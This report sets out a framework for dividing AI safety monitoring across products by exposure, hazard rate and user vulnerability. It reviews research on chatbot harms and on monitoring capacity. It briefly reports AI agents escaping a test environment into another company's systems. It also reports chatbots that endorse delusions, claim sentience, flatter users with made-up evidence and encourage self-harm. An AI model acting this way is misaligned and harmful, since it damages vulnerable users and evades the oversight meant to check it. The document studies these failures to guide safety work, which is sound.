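# Allocating AI safety monitoring across deployments that differ in exposure and user vulnerability

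## The allocation problem and the quantities in it

Allocating safety effort across deployments means dividing limited expert attention among the products in which a company runs an AI model. Suppose a safety team has 20 reviewer-weeks a month (a reviewer-week is one person's working week) and must decide how many to give each of four products: a general assistant, a companion app, a coding tool and a tutor for teenagers. The team can look for failures before users find them, inspect real conversations, or change a product when something goes wrong, but it cannot do all of this thoroughly for all four. The assistant has by far the most traffic. The companion app and the tutor have little, but lonely people and young people use them, and a bad reply there may do more damage.

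No published work appears to answer that question in full for AI products, but parts of an answer exist in other fields. Disaster-risk analysis has a formula for the size of a problem, optimisation has rules for dividing a budget, and studies of inspections, aid and medical treatment have tested ways of choosing whom to reach first. Combining these methods requires a fixed set of terms.

### Deployments and expected harm

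A deployment is one setting in which a model runs, such as a product, an interface or a customer's application, with its own users and traffic. The same model can behave well in one deployment and badly in another because different people ask it for different things. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy give the example of teachers who draft lesson plans and software developers who write code in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). They warn that auditing a model's performance across all tasks requires care when some tasks tend to draw out bad behaviour.

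Three quantities describe the harm that a deployment is likely to do. Exposure (E) is how much use there is that could go wrong, here counted in conversations a month. The hazard rate (h) is the share of conversations in which the model does something harmful. Vulnerability (v) is the expected harm from one harmful reply, given who the users are and the situation they are in. Multiplying them gives

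$$\text{expected harm} = E \times h \times v$$

E × h is the expected number of harmful replies per month, and multiplying it by v gives the expected harm. The unit of harm is arbitrary, and here one unit is the average harm from one harmful reply in the general assistant.

This is a special case of the usual definition of risk as expected loss. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a period, which is the sum of every possible outcome's loss multiplied by its probability. Here each conversation is a trial, h is the probability that it goes wrong, and v is the average loss when it does. Banerjee and Raju also note that the same risk can lead to harms of different severity for different users and operating contexts, so v is a property of the deployment rather than the model.

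When users within one deployment differ, total expected harm is the sum of the formula's results for each group. Suppose the assistant has 100 million conversations a month and gives one harmful reply per million. In 90 million of these conversations the user's v is 0.5, and in the other 10 million it is 5.5. Expected harm is 45 + 55 = 100 units, the same as if everyone had the average v of 1. Now suppose the rate of harmful replies in the smaller group doubles to two per million, perhaps because its members raise harder subjects. The sum becomes 45 + 110 = 155 units. Multiplying the averages (100 million conversations, 1.1 harmful replies per million, v of 1) would give only 110.

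The remaining two quantities describe what the team can do about the harm. Effort is the limited resource it divides among deployments, such as reviewer-weeks or reviewed conversations. Responsiveness (k) is how fast harm falls as effort is added in a deployment. It is not in the formula for expected harm, so two deployments with equal expected harm can differ greatly in responsiveness. In one, most harmful replies might come from a single bad instruction that a reviewer can find and fix within a week. In the other, they might be scattered over hundreds of unrelated subjects, so that a week's work reduces the total very little. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists helping organisations allocate resources "by ranking risk reduction efforts" among the uses of risk management. Such a ranking can differ from a ranking of risks, because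 a large risk may be one that nobody yet knows how to reduce.

### Where the formula comes from

The multiplication comes from the study of earthquakes and floods. In July 1979 the Office of the United Nations Disaster Relief Co-ordinator (UNDRO) brought scientists and planners to Geneva, partly to clear up confusion over terms. UNDRO's earlier studies had used "vulnerability" for the product of hazard and damage probability, roughly what others called risk. Fournier d'Albe of UNESCO had defined risk as the product of seismic hazard, vulnerability and value, where vulnerability was the proportion of the value that an earthquake would destroy.

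The definitions in UNDRO's *Report of Expert Group*, which has a foreword of August 1980, are close to his. Hazard is the probability that a potentially damaging event occurs in a given area and period. Vulnerability is the degree of loss on a scale from 0 (no damage) to 1 (total loss). Risk is the expected loss of life, property and economic activity, and it comes from combining hazard and vulnerability with the "elements at risk", meaning the people, buildings and activities in the area. An annex writes out the calculation for events of every size. If p(x) is the probability density of an event of magnitude x, and α(x) is the degree of damage at that magnitude, the expected loss per element at risk is

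$$\int \alpha(x)\,p(x)\,dx$$

Even in 1980, UNDRO's product of three numbers was shorthand for a sum over tremors of every size. For an AI product, the corresponding sum is over kinds of user.

Current UN usage is looser. *Disaster risk* (2017), a glossary entry from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), treats risk as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity but does not specify the function. UNDRR's *Exposure* (2017) gives the number of people or types of assets in an area as possible measures of exposure. Its *Vulnerability* (2017) defines vulnerability as the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make people or assets more susceptible to hazards. Explanatory material such as PreventionWeb's *Disaster Risk* still uses the simple product.

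Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) applied the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability to AI in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide to existential risks, which are those that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. They illustrated it with a chemical plant, whose operator can reduce hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building far from towns, and vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. They called the equation "notional" and explained that the multiplication sign only means that the factors interact.

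For AI deployments the multiplication can be literal, because the factors are conversations, harmful replies per conversation, and harm per harmful reply, so their units cancel. A literal product counts a thousand small harms exactly as much as one harm a thousand times as large. Hendrycks and Mazeika reject that kind of trade for existential risks, which in their view nobody can tolerate even once. E × h × v suits recurring harms that can sensibly be added together, but it is a poor guide to a catastrophe that would happen at most once.

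### Vulnerable users, vulnerable software and severity

In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. Writers on AI risk have applied the word to systems, to people and to both. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C²AIRA)* (2023), a survey of assessment frameworks, uses it for the characteristics and circumstances that make an AI system susceptible to a hazard. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) adapts a scheme from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and its examples of vulnerability are personal attributes such as economic conditions and education. In assessing severity, however, it counts the vulnerability of both the system and its users. Hendrycks and Mazeika also include weaknesses in the system, since they treat research on making models robust as a way to reduce vulnerability.

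Here v refers only to people. A flaw that lets someone talk a model past its safeguards makes harmful replies more frequent, so it raises h rather than v. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An engineer can patch the flaw, but the patch does not make a bereaved person using the companion app less vulnerable.

Exposure also needs to be separated from severity, because heavy traffic makes harmful replies more numerous but not more severe. Hendrycks and Mazeika include severity in the hazard term, while E × h × v includes it in v. This means v depends on the kind of harmful reply as well as the person who receives it. For example, wrong advice about a drug dose and a rude remark do different damage to the same reader. A deployment that produces both needs a separate h and v for each, and its total is the sum of the two products.

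### What each kind of effort changes

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail so that its makers can repair the fault. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes it as auditing in which testers play the attacker, and traces how it broadened from security flaws to harmful, biased or misleading behaviour. Red-teaming lowers h in the formula only once someone has repaired the fault. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that repairs to a live product have to happen fast, which rules out retraining the whole model.

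Monitoring means inspecting real use to detect harm or misuse. On its own, it changes none of the three factors. It gives the team an estimate of h and a list of cases to investigate, and harm falls when someone acts on them. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that monitoring reduces exposure to hazards, but this is true only if someone responds to what it finds. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on June 27, and the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach.

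Intervention means acting on a deployment or its users, and it can change any of the factors. Switching off a risky feature lowers E, changing how the model responds lowers h, and putting a distressed user in touch with a person who can help lowers v. Lowering E is the crudest option because it also removes any good the product was doing. Expected harm does not include that loss.

### What is scarce

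Automated monitors, which are AI models that read the output of other models, can get through most of the traffic, so reading transcripts is no longer the tightest limit. People still have to work out what happened and decide what to do. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August 2026, OpenAI set a goal of "covering all workloads where the model is connected to tools". Under the same plan, the most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

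Monitors can flag far more transcripts than people review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gathers figures that Anthropic disclosed about its internal AI agents. Monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. The ratio may not carry over to customer products, because these agents work inside the company. The 50 are also not a random sample, because automated filtering selects them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that an incident producing 5,000 flags would take about two years to review at that rate.

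Responding to a flag also takes time. In one OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

Cheap monitoring therefore shifts the allocation problem to human review. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) finds the same problem in business settings such as customer service audits. The AI signal costs little, but its reliability is uneven and unknown. Human checking is expensive, so the business has to decide where to use it. In safety monitoring, the 20 reviewer-weeks have to cover expert review, investigation and repair.

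### Four deployments

The numbers below are invented to make the arithmetic easy. How well anyone can measure E and v in real products is a separate question. The hazard rate is one harmful reply per million conversations in every deployment.

| Deployment | E (million conversations a month) | v (units per harmful reply) | Expected harm (units a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | 100 | 1 | 100 |
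| Companion app | 5 | 30 | 150 |
| Coding tool | 60 | 0.2 | 12 |
| Tutor for teenagers | 2 | 40 | 80 |
| All four | 167 | | 342 |

A different product ranks first for exposure, user vulnerability and expected harm. The assistant has the highest exposure, followed by the coding tool, the companion app and the tutor. The tutor has the most vulnerable users, followed by the companion app, the assistant and the coding tool. The companion app has the highest expected harm, followed by the assistant, the tutor and the coding tool. Together, the companion app and the tutor account for 4 per cent of the conversations and 67 per cent of the expected harm, while the coding tool accounts for more than a third of the conversations and less than 4 per cent of the expected harm.

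The third order is only as reliable as the values of v used to produce it. If a harmful reply in the companion app did 15 units of harm instead of 30, the app would fall from first place to third, with 75 units. Even a correct order does not determine how many weeks each product should get, and rules that turn such rankings into budgets can perform quite differently on these same four products.

Suppose each reviewer in this example can read 500 conversations a week. Twenty reviewer-weeks then cover 10,000 of the month's 167 million conversations. If the team picked them at random, it would find a harmful reply about once in eight years. Suppose instead that a monitor flags one conversation in a thousand and, optimistically, misses nothing harmful. The month's 167 harmful replies are then among 167,000 flags, and reading 10,000 of those at random would find about ten. The team would still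 leave 94 per cent of the flags unread, so it has to choose which deployments' flags to read.

This setup makes several simplifying assumptions, which later steps relax. The hazard rate is the same in every product, although a companion app may well go wrong more often than a coding tool. The team knows E and v exactly, and everyone within a deployment is equally vulnerable. The products do not yet differ in responsiveness, and work on one has no effect on the other three, even though a repair to a shared model could lower h in all of them. Users and attackers do not change their behavior in response to anything the team does. A unit of harm counts the same no matter who suffers it.

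## What is known about exposure and vulnerability in AI deployments

The four products above had invented values of E and v. A company can measure E fairly easily by counting the conversations in each of its products. Its logs don't record how badly a wrong reply would hurt the person reading it, so researchers look for signs of vulnerability in what people type. The largest attempt so far covers only Anthropic's chatbot Claude.

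### A week of Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations on the consumer site Claude.ai from between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for disempowerment, which they define as a person coming to believe false things about reality, making value judgments that are not really their own, or acting against their own values. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user meant harm. A larger model then rated the rest, from none to severe, for their potential to disempower the user in each of these three ways. Severe potential for reality distortion, for example, means that the chatbot confirms a delusional belief or supplies fabricated information.

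The same model rated four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely: the user's vulnerability, attachment to the chatbot, dependence on it, and deference to it as an authority. Mild vulnerability means the user is under stress but coping, while severe vulnerability means the user is in acute crisis or imminent danger.

Severe potential for reality distortion, the most common of the three kinds, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and severe vulnerability appeared in about one in 300. At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion and about 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user.

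The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment varied widely by subject. It was about 8 per cent for relationships and lifestyle, roughly 5 per cent for healthcare and wellness and for society and culture, and below 1 per cent for software development. Technical subjects like software made up about 40 per cent of the traffic. If 1 per cent of all technical conversations had this potential, conversations about relationships and lifestyle would match their number with only 5 per cent of the traffic.

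Disempowerment potential also rose with the user's vulnerability at each step from none to severe. The other three factors showed a similar, though sometimes less regular, pattern. Among conversations with this potential, signs that the user had actually come to believe or do something harmful were also more frequent when the user was more vulnerable. In this report's terms, h rises with v among the users of one product, so multiplying the averages would understate the harm, as in the earlier example of the general assistant.

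Some of this rise may come from the method. The same model gave both ratings for each transcript, so a dramatic transcript could raise both. The severely vulnerable users whom Sharma and colleagues describe also tended to have very long conversations, often of 30 to 200 exchanges, which gave the chatbot more chances to go wrong. The model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

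Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation, as did those in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. The share was below average when users had acted on the chatbot's words, often because they then regretted it. A safety team that used complaints to decide which conversations to read would therefore miss many users whom a chatbot had misled. However, the ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply.

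In the same feedback data, the share of worrying conversations grew over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Signs of vulnerability also became more common. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether users had become more vulnerable, had become more willing to talk about their troubles, or were different people from those who gave feedback a year earlier.

### Why potential harm is easier to measure

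Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what happened next. They compare the chatbot to a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness. The doctor could therefore disempower the patient, but whether that happens depends on how well the doctor acts in the patient's interests. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot to write a break-up message may be delegating a decision they will regret, or may just want help with the wording. To tell which, a researcher would need to know the person's values and what became of the relationship.

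A few users later told the chatbot what they had done. Some had sent messages it drafted and later told it "it wasn't me". Others had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of beliefs it had endorsed. Counting such signs, Sharma and colleagues found actual distortion of people's beliefs about reality in 0.048 per cent of conversations, actual distortion of their actions in 0.018 per cent, and no cases of actual distortion of their value judgments. They think these rates are probably lower bounds, because most people who had adopted a false belief still held it and had nothing to report.

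None of these percentages can go directly into E × h × v. The 0.076 per cent figure includes conversations in which harm might have happened, so it probably overstates h, and the 0.048 per cent figure excludes harm that nobody mentioned. Neither reflects severity, so a person who cancels a subscription because of a delusion counts the same as one who moves house because of a delusion.

### Distress among ChatGPT's users

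On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many people use ChatGPT while in serious distress, alongside *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, a post about changes to the chatbot's default model. According to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, 0.07 per cent of users in a given week show signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent express suicidal intent, and 0.15 per cent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so these rates equate to 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million expressing suicidal intent.

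These rates still appear to be the latest. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February and announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. In April, Information for Practice's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI’s mental health threat* (2026), reposted from the health news site STAT, relied on the October rates. If the rates have not changed, 900 million weekly users would include about 630,000 with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.35 million expressing suicidal intent.

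We cannot infer how often the model fails distressed users from the number of such users. The technology news site DIGIT reported that OpenAI's updated model gave acceptable answers in 92 per cent of tests on psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, and in 91 per cent of tests on suicide. The remaining 8 or 9 per cent should not be used as h for these users. OpenAI explained in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* that it built its mental health tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

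OpenAI also gave rates per message. The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025) reported signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.01 per cent of messages, and DIGIT reported a rate of 0.03 per cent for emotional attachment.

| What the rate counts | Service | Unit | Rate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe vulnerability | Claude.ai | Conversations | about 0.3 |
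| Severe potential for reality distortion | Claude.ai | Conversations | 0.076 |
| Signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT | Weekly users | 0.07 |
| Signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT | Messages | 0.01 |
| Suicidal intent | ChatGPT | Weekly users | 0.15 |
| Heightened emotional attachment | ChatGPT | Weekly users | 0.15 |
| Heightened emotional attachment | ChatGPT | Messages | 0.03 |

With a rate per user and a rate per message for the same condition, it might seem possible to work out whether vulnerable people are heavy users. Let R be the number of messages that an affected user sends, relative to the average user, and let f be the fraction of those messages that show the signs. Then

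$$\text{share of messages} = \text{share of users} \times R \times f$$

For psychosis and mania, R × f is 0.01 / 0.07, or one-seventh. Affected people may send as many messages as everyone else (R = 1), with one in seven of their messages showing signs. Or they may send ten times as many, with one in 70 showing signs, or half as many, with two in seven showing signs. All three cases fit the published rates, so outsiders cannot use those rates to tell whether people with signs of psychosis or mania use ChatGPT more or less than others. Rounding in the rates adds more uncertainty. Researchers have to follow individual people to find out whether exposure and vulnerability are correlated.

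### Heavy use, loneliness and dependence

In 2025, Phang and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab analysed ChatGPT conversations for emotional content and ran a randomised trial in which about 1,000 people used the chatbot for four weeks. The heaviest users reported more dependence on it, and in the trial heavier use was also associated with more loneliness. The researchers randomly assigned participants to features such as text or voice, but participants chose how much time to spend, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more.

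Heavy users are the more vulnerable ones under either explanation, so monitors can decide where to look for harm without knowing which is correct. The choice of intervention, however, depends on the cause. If heavy use causes loneliness, limiting use lowers v as well as E, but if loneliness causes heavy use, the same limit may only take away a comfort. Sharma and colleagues cite two other randomised trials from 2025, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, of the psychological effects of sustained use. Neither found a clear long-term benefit.

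### Delusional spirals

The most extreme cases on record are delusional spirals, in which a person becomes more and more certain of an outlandish belief over a long exchange with a chatbot. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, or whose families did. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, about 250 per person. An AI model labelled every message, and people checked a sample of the labels. Signs of delusional thinking appeared in 15.5 per cent of the users' messages. Some users believed they had discovered new physics, and about half the logs included discussions of the chatbot being sentient.

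After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after a message without it. After the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer. Moore and colleagues suggest that such messages may keep people talking, but people who are already absorbed in a conversation may also be more likely to express romantic interest.

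The chatbots often responded poorly to people in crisis. The 19 users sent 69 messages that expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 per cent of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 per cent. The four-product example assumed a much lower rate of one harmful reply per million conversations, but the 9.9 per cent figure covers only crisis messages from a few people, most of whom were talking to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Many of the 19 came from a support group, and some had appeared in news stories. Because there was no comparison group of unharmed users, their logs cannot show how often heavy use ends in harm.

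Newer models do not reliably behave better on the same material. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took excerpts from 18 of the logs and had older and newer models write the chatbot's next reply at each point. In the original logs, 86 per cent of the chatbot's replies in these excerpts showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient. The figure was 16 per cent for GPT-5.4, but 64 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 70 per cent for a version of xAI's Grok 4.20. Every model scored below the original logs, partly because the researchers had picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. When they ran the older GPT-4o again on these excerpts, it scored 50 per cent, lower than the Gemini and Grok models.

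When researchers put 350 earlier messages in front of an excerpt, the rate of failures to discourage self-harm after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. The longer version could only come from conversations with that many earlier messages, so the two percentages may describe somewhat different people. Still, h may not be fixed for a deployment. If it rises as a conversation gets longer, the people who talk longest get the worst replies, and a monitor that reads short extracts will underestimate the risk to them.

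### A rational user can spiral too

People with no known prior weakness can also spiral into delusion while using a chatbot. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using one for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and he cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) cite his case in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* and ask whether a perfectly rational person could spiral too. They model the user as an ideal Bayesian, who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

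In the simulation, a user wants to know whether a claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe, and starts out thinking it equally likely to be true or false. In each round she states an opinion, "safe" or "dangerous", with probabilities equal to her current beliefs. The chatbot holds two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make something up. The user then updates her belief. The chatbot is sycophantic in a fraction π of rounds and impartial in the rest.

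A user who thinks the chatbot is impartial treats each report as honest evidence, so each one multiplies her odds on the answer it supports by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. If she starts at even odds and receives twelve more reports for the false answer than for the true one, her odds on the false answer rise to about 130 to 1. This exceeds the 99 per cent certainty that Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral. An impartial chatbot will almost never produce such an imbalance by chance, but a sycophantic one easily does, because each report makes her more likely to repeat the same opinion, which the chatbot then supports again.

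Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot and significantly more common even at π = 0.1. With a fully sycophantic chatbot, half of the users became certain of the false answer. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the rate, but not to the impartial level, because a chatbot can mislead by choosing which truths to mention. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped, and they could detect the sycophancy when it flattered them most of the time. At moderate levels of sycophancy, even warned users sometimes spiralled.

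This result comes from a simulation in which the chatbot is the user's only source of information, whereas a real user can ask a friend or read a newspaper. It still weakens the idea that a company could identify everyone at risk in advance, because the simulated users all start out identical and the conversation alone determines who ends up deluded.

### The same advice for different people

Vulnerable people may receive worse replies and may also suffer more from the same reply, and most of this research mixes the two effects. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, separated them by keeping the reply fixed and changing the person. They used Reddit posts to write questions about health and money that anyone might ask, and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented clients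 of low, medium and high vulnerability. The highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. An AI judge then scored each reply from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first for a generic user and then for each client.

The answers scored about 5, or "safe", for a generic user and 5 to 6 for users with low vulnerability. For users with medium vulnerability, financial advice kept roughly the same score, but health advice dropped to about 4. For highly vulnerable users, the score fell to about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", with all three models and in both subjects.

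Users might close this gap by mentioning their circumstances. To test that, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the client to each question and collected new answers. For highly vulnerable clients, the score rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score from a judge who did not know the client's situation. Scores were similar whether the added facts were those professionals considered most relevant or those ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention, and the two lists largely overlapped.

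This is the nearest thing to a direct measurement of v, but the scores only rank harm and don't measure its size. A score of 3 instead of 5 does not mean that a bad reply does twice the damage, let alone the thirty times that separates the companion app from the general assistant in the four-product example. The judge was also an AI model whose scores nobody had checked against those of human experts, and it may have marked answers down simply because the client's description sounded alarming. The result is still relevant to human review, because a reviewer who doesn't know who received a flagged reply is in the same position as the judge with the generic user, and will tend to rate the reply as safe.

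### A trait or a situation

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Situating Vulnerability* that vulnerability is better understood as a situation a person is in than as a personal trait, which is how the client profiles in that experiment treat it. The same person may be safe in one conversation and at risk in the next. They define a vulnerability situation by four elements: the user's condition, the content of the conversation, the developing relationship with the chatbot, and the technical setting, such as whether the product remembers past conversations or presents itself as a companion.

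They mainly criticize the practice of listing vulnerable groups and applying stricter rules to them. They argue that such a list never ends and that its categories overlap. They give the example of a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse, and ask which category's rules should apply. People can also become vulnerable within a couple of months, after a divorce or a diagnosis. Lists also label people as fragile and give no protection to those who fit no category, however much trouble they are in.

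Xu and colleagues make an exception for children. A chatbot may shape what a child expects from relationships before the child can question it, and the conversation may show no sign of this. A system that responds only to signs of distress will miss this influence, so it has to account for age from the start. They would keep group membership as one piece of prior information that raises the level of protection but does not determine the response.

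A team can use both views to divide a budget. When it plans a month ahead, it does not know who will be bereaved, but it does know that teenagers use the tutor and lonely people use the companion app. A deployment's v is then an average over the situations its users are likely to be in. During the month, monitoring can identify conversations in which v is much higher than that average. A team that relied only on the average would assign a grieving user of the coding tool a v of 0.2.

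### What counting conversations leaves out

Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, as does E, which gives more weight to people who have more conversations. Suppose a product has 1,000 users, of whom ten are severely vulnerable and have 30 conversations a week each, while the other 990 have three each. The vulnerable users are 1 per cent of the people but account for 9 per cent of the conversations. That weighting is correct if every conversation carries a separate risk of harm, but misleading if the harm to a person happens once or builds up over months.

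Spirals build up across conversations, so a study that treats each conversation separately would count the logs of those 19 people as 4,761 unrelated cases, many of them harmless on their own. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts, and they acknowledge that they could not follow users from one conversation to another.

How common a use seems can also depend on whether people or conversations are counted. Moore and colleagues collected survey figures showing that 24 per cent of US adults had used chatbots for mental health. They also cite Anthropic's estimate that only 2.9 per cent of Claude conversations were for emotional support, companionship or similar purposes. The two figures cover different populations and use different definitions, but both could be right even for the same people, since someone who asks about anxiety once a year and about spreadsheets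 every day counts in the survey but adds little to the share of conversations.

Vulnerability also goes undetected unless someone reveals it. A person in a crisis who asks a coding tool to fix a bug will probably not mention the crisis, so a classifier will rate them as stable. The same person might talk about little else in a companion app. Measured differences in v between products therefore partly reflect how much people disclose, and the coding tool's low v is probably an underestimate. A company could try to infer vulnerability from other data, but that raises privacy problems.

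### Which way the correlation runs

Within a single deployment, exposure and vulnerability probably rise together. The heaviest users in the OpenAI and MIT research were lonelier and more dependent, and the people in the delusional spirals had used chatbots very heavily. The hazard rate also seems to rise with vulnerability and conversation length. The evidence for all of this is limited to correlations, ratings by AI models, and a few people who came forward because something had gone wrong. OpenAI's own rates are compatible with vulnerable people being either heavy or light users.

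Across deployments, exposure and vulnerability may well be negatively correlated. On Claude.ai, technical subjects had the most traffic and little disempowerment potential, while the riskiest subjects had less traffic. If products follow the same pattern, a company's busiest deployments will tend to be those with the least vulnerable users, as with the coding tool and the tutor in the example. But subjects within one chatbot are only a proxy for separate products, and companion apps can be very large. Replika's maker claimed more than 40 million users in 2025. The pattern may also be weakening, since the six riskiest subjects all grew as a share of conversations over the year in the feedback data that Sharma and colleagues examined.

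A company could check whether exposure and vulnerability are positively or negatively correlated across its own products by running the same classifier on all of them and counting both conversations and people. No company appears to have published such a comparison.

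## Ranking deployments by a single number

A company has to assign its reviewers even if it has not measured how exposure and vulnerability are related. The usual shortcut is a single-index rule, which reduces each deployment to one number and assigns effort by that number. Regulators use the same shortcut to decide which services to supervise most closely, so many working examples come from law.

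Comparing such rules on the four products requires an assumption about how much harm a week of work removes. Suppose that m reviewer-weeks in a deployment avert this share of its expected harm:

$$1 - e^{-0.1m}$$

The first week averts 9.5 per cent of the harm, and each further week averts 9.5 per cent of what remains. Five weeks avert 39 per cent, ten avert 63 per cent and all twenty avert 86 per cent. These figures use a responsiveness, k, of 0.1, which for now is the same in every product.

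The team can use an index to give all 20 weeks to the top-ranked product or to divide the weeks in proportion to each product's score. Without an index, it could give each product five weeks. This equal split averts 134.6 of the 342 units of harm a month, so an index that averts less is not worth using.

### Exposure alone

If users were equally vulnerable in every deployment and every product went wrong equally often, ranking deployments by exposure would give the same order as ranking them by expected harm.

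The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, puts its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" and placed the platforms Reddit and Roblox in the same tier (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold (Search Engine Journal, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*). Reddit reported 57.2 million. Roblox, a games platform popular with children, had 46.6 million, less than two million above the threshold (Mondaq, *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*).

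The DSA addresses vulnerability only in services that have passed its user threshold. By January 2027, the three services must assess and reduce the risks they pose, including harm to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being. They also need a yearly outside audit. A companion app with five million lonely users in the EU has none of these extra duties, and a large service can leave the tier if it stays below 45 million users for a year.

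The count can also cover the wrong part of a product. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that people who use ChatGPT to search are only a portion of its EU users, and that ordinary chat does not necessarily involve the web. It is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function in its own right. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating chat as a "related system", which OpenAI would then have to include in its risk assessment. Until someone settles this, the number that triggered supervision covers only people using search, although a person in distress is more likely to be using chat.

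User numbers have a smaller role in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 51* page says the law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (elementary calculations). This automatic trigger is a rough measure of what the model can do. The Commission can also designate other models case by case, based on an overall judgment. The European Commission's *Recital 111* lists the number of business and end users among the criteria for these decisions in Annex XIII of the Act, along with the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its training data.

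Exposure is a poor basis for allocating the team's time across the four products. Giving all 20 weeks to the general assistant averts 86.5 units of harm. Dividing the weeks in proportion to traffic gives the assistant 12.0 weeks, the coding tool 7.2, the companion app 0.6 and the tutor 0.2, and averts 86.6 units. This gains almost nothing because most of the weeks taken from the assistant go to the coding tool, which has only 12 units of harm to avert. A DSA-style threshold does even worse. If the team split its time evenly between the two products above a threshold of 50 million conversations, it would avert 70.8 units, about half of what an equal split across all four achieves.

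### Vulnerability alone

Ranking deployments by user vulnerability works when they have similar traffic, because vulnerability then accounts for most of the difference in expected harm. It also makes sense when society has decided that some people deserve protection no matter how few they are, which is how most laws on children work.

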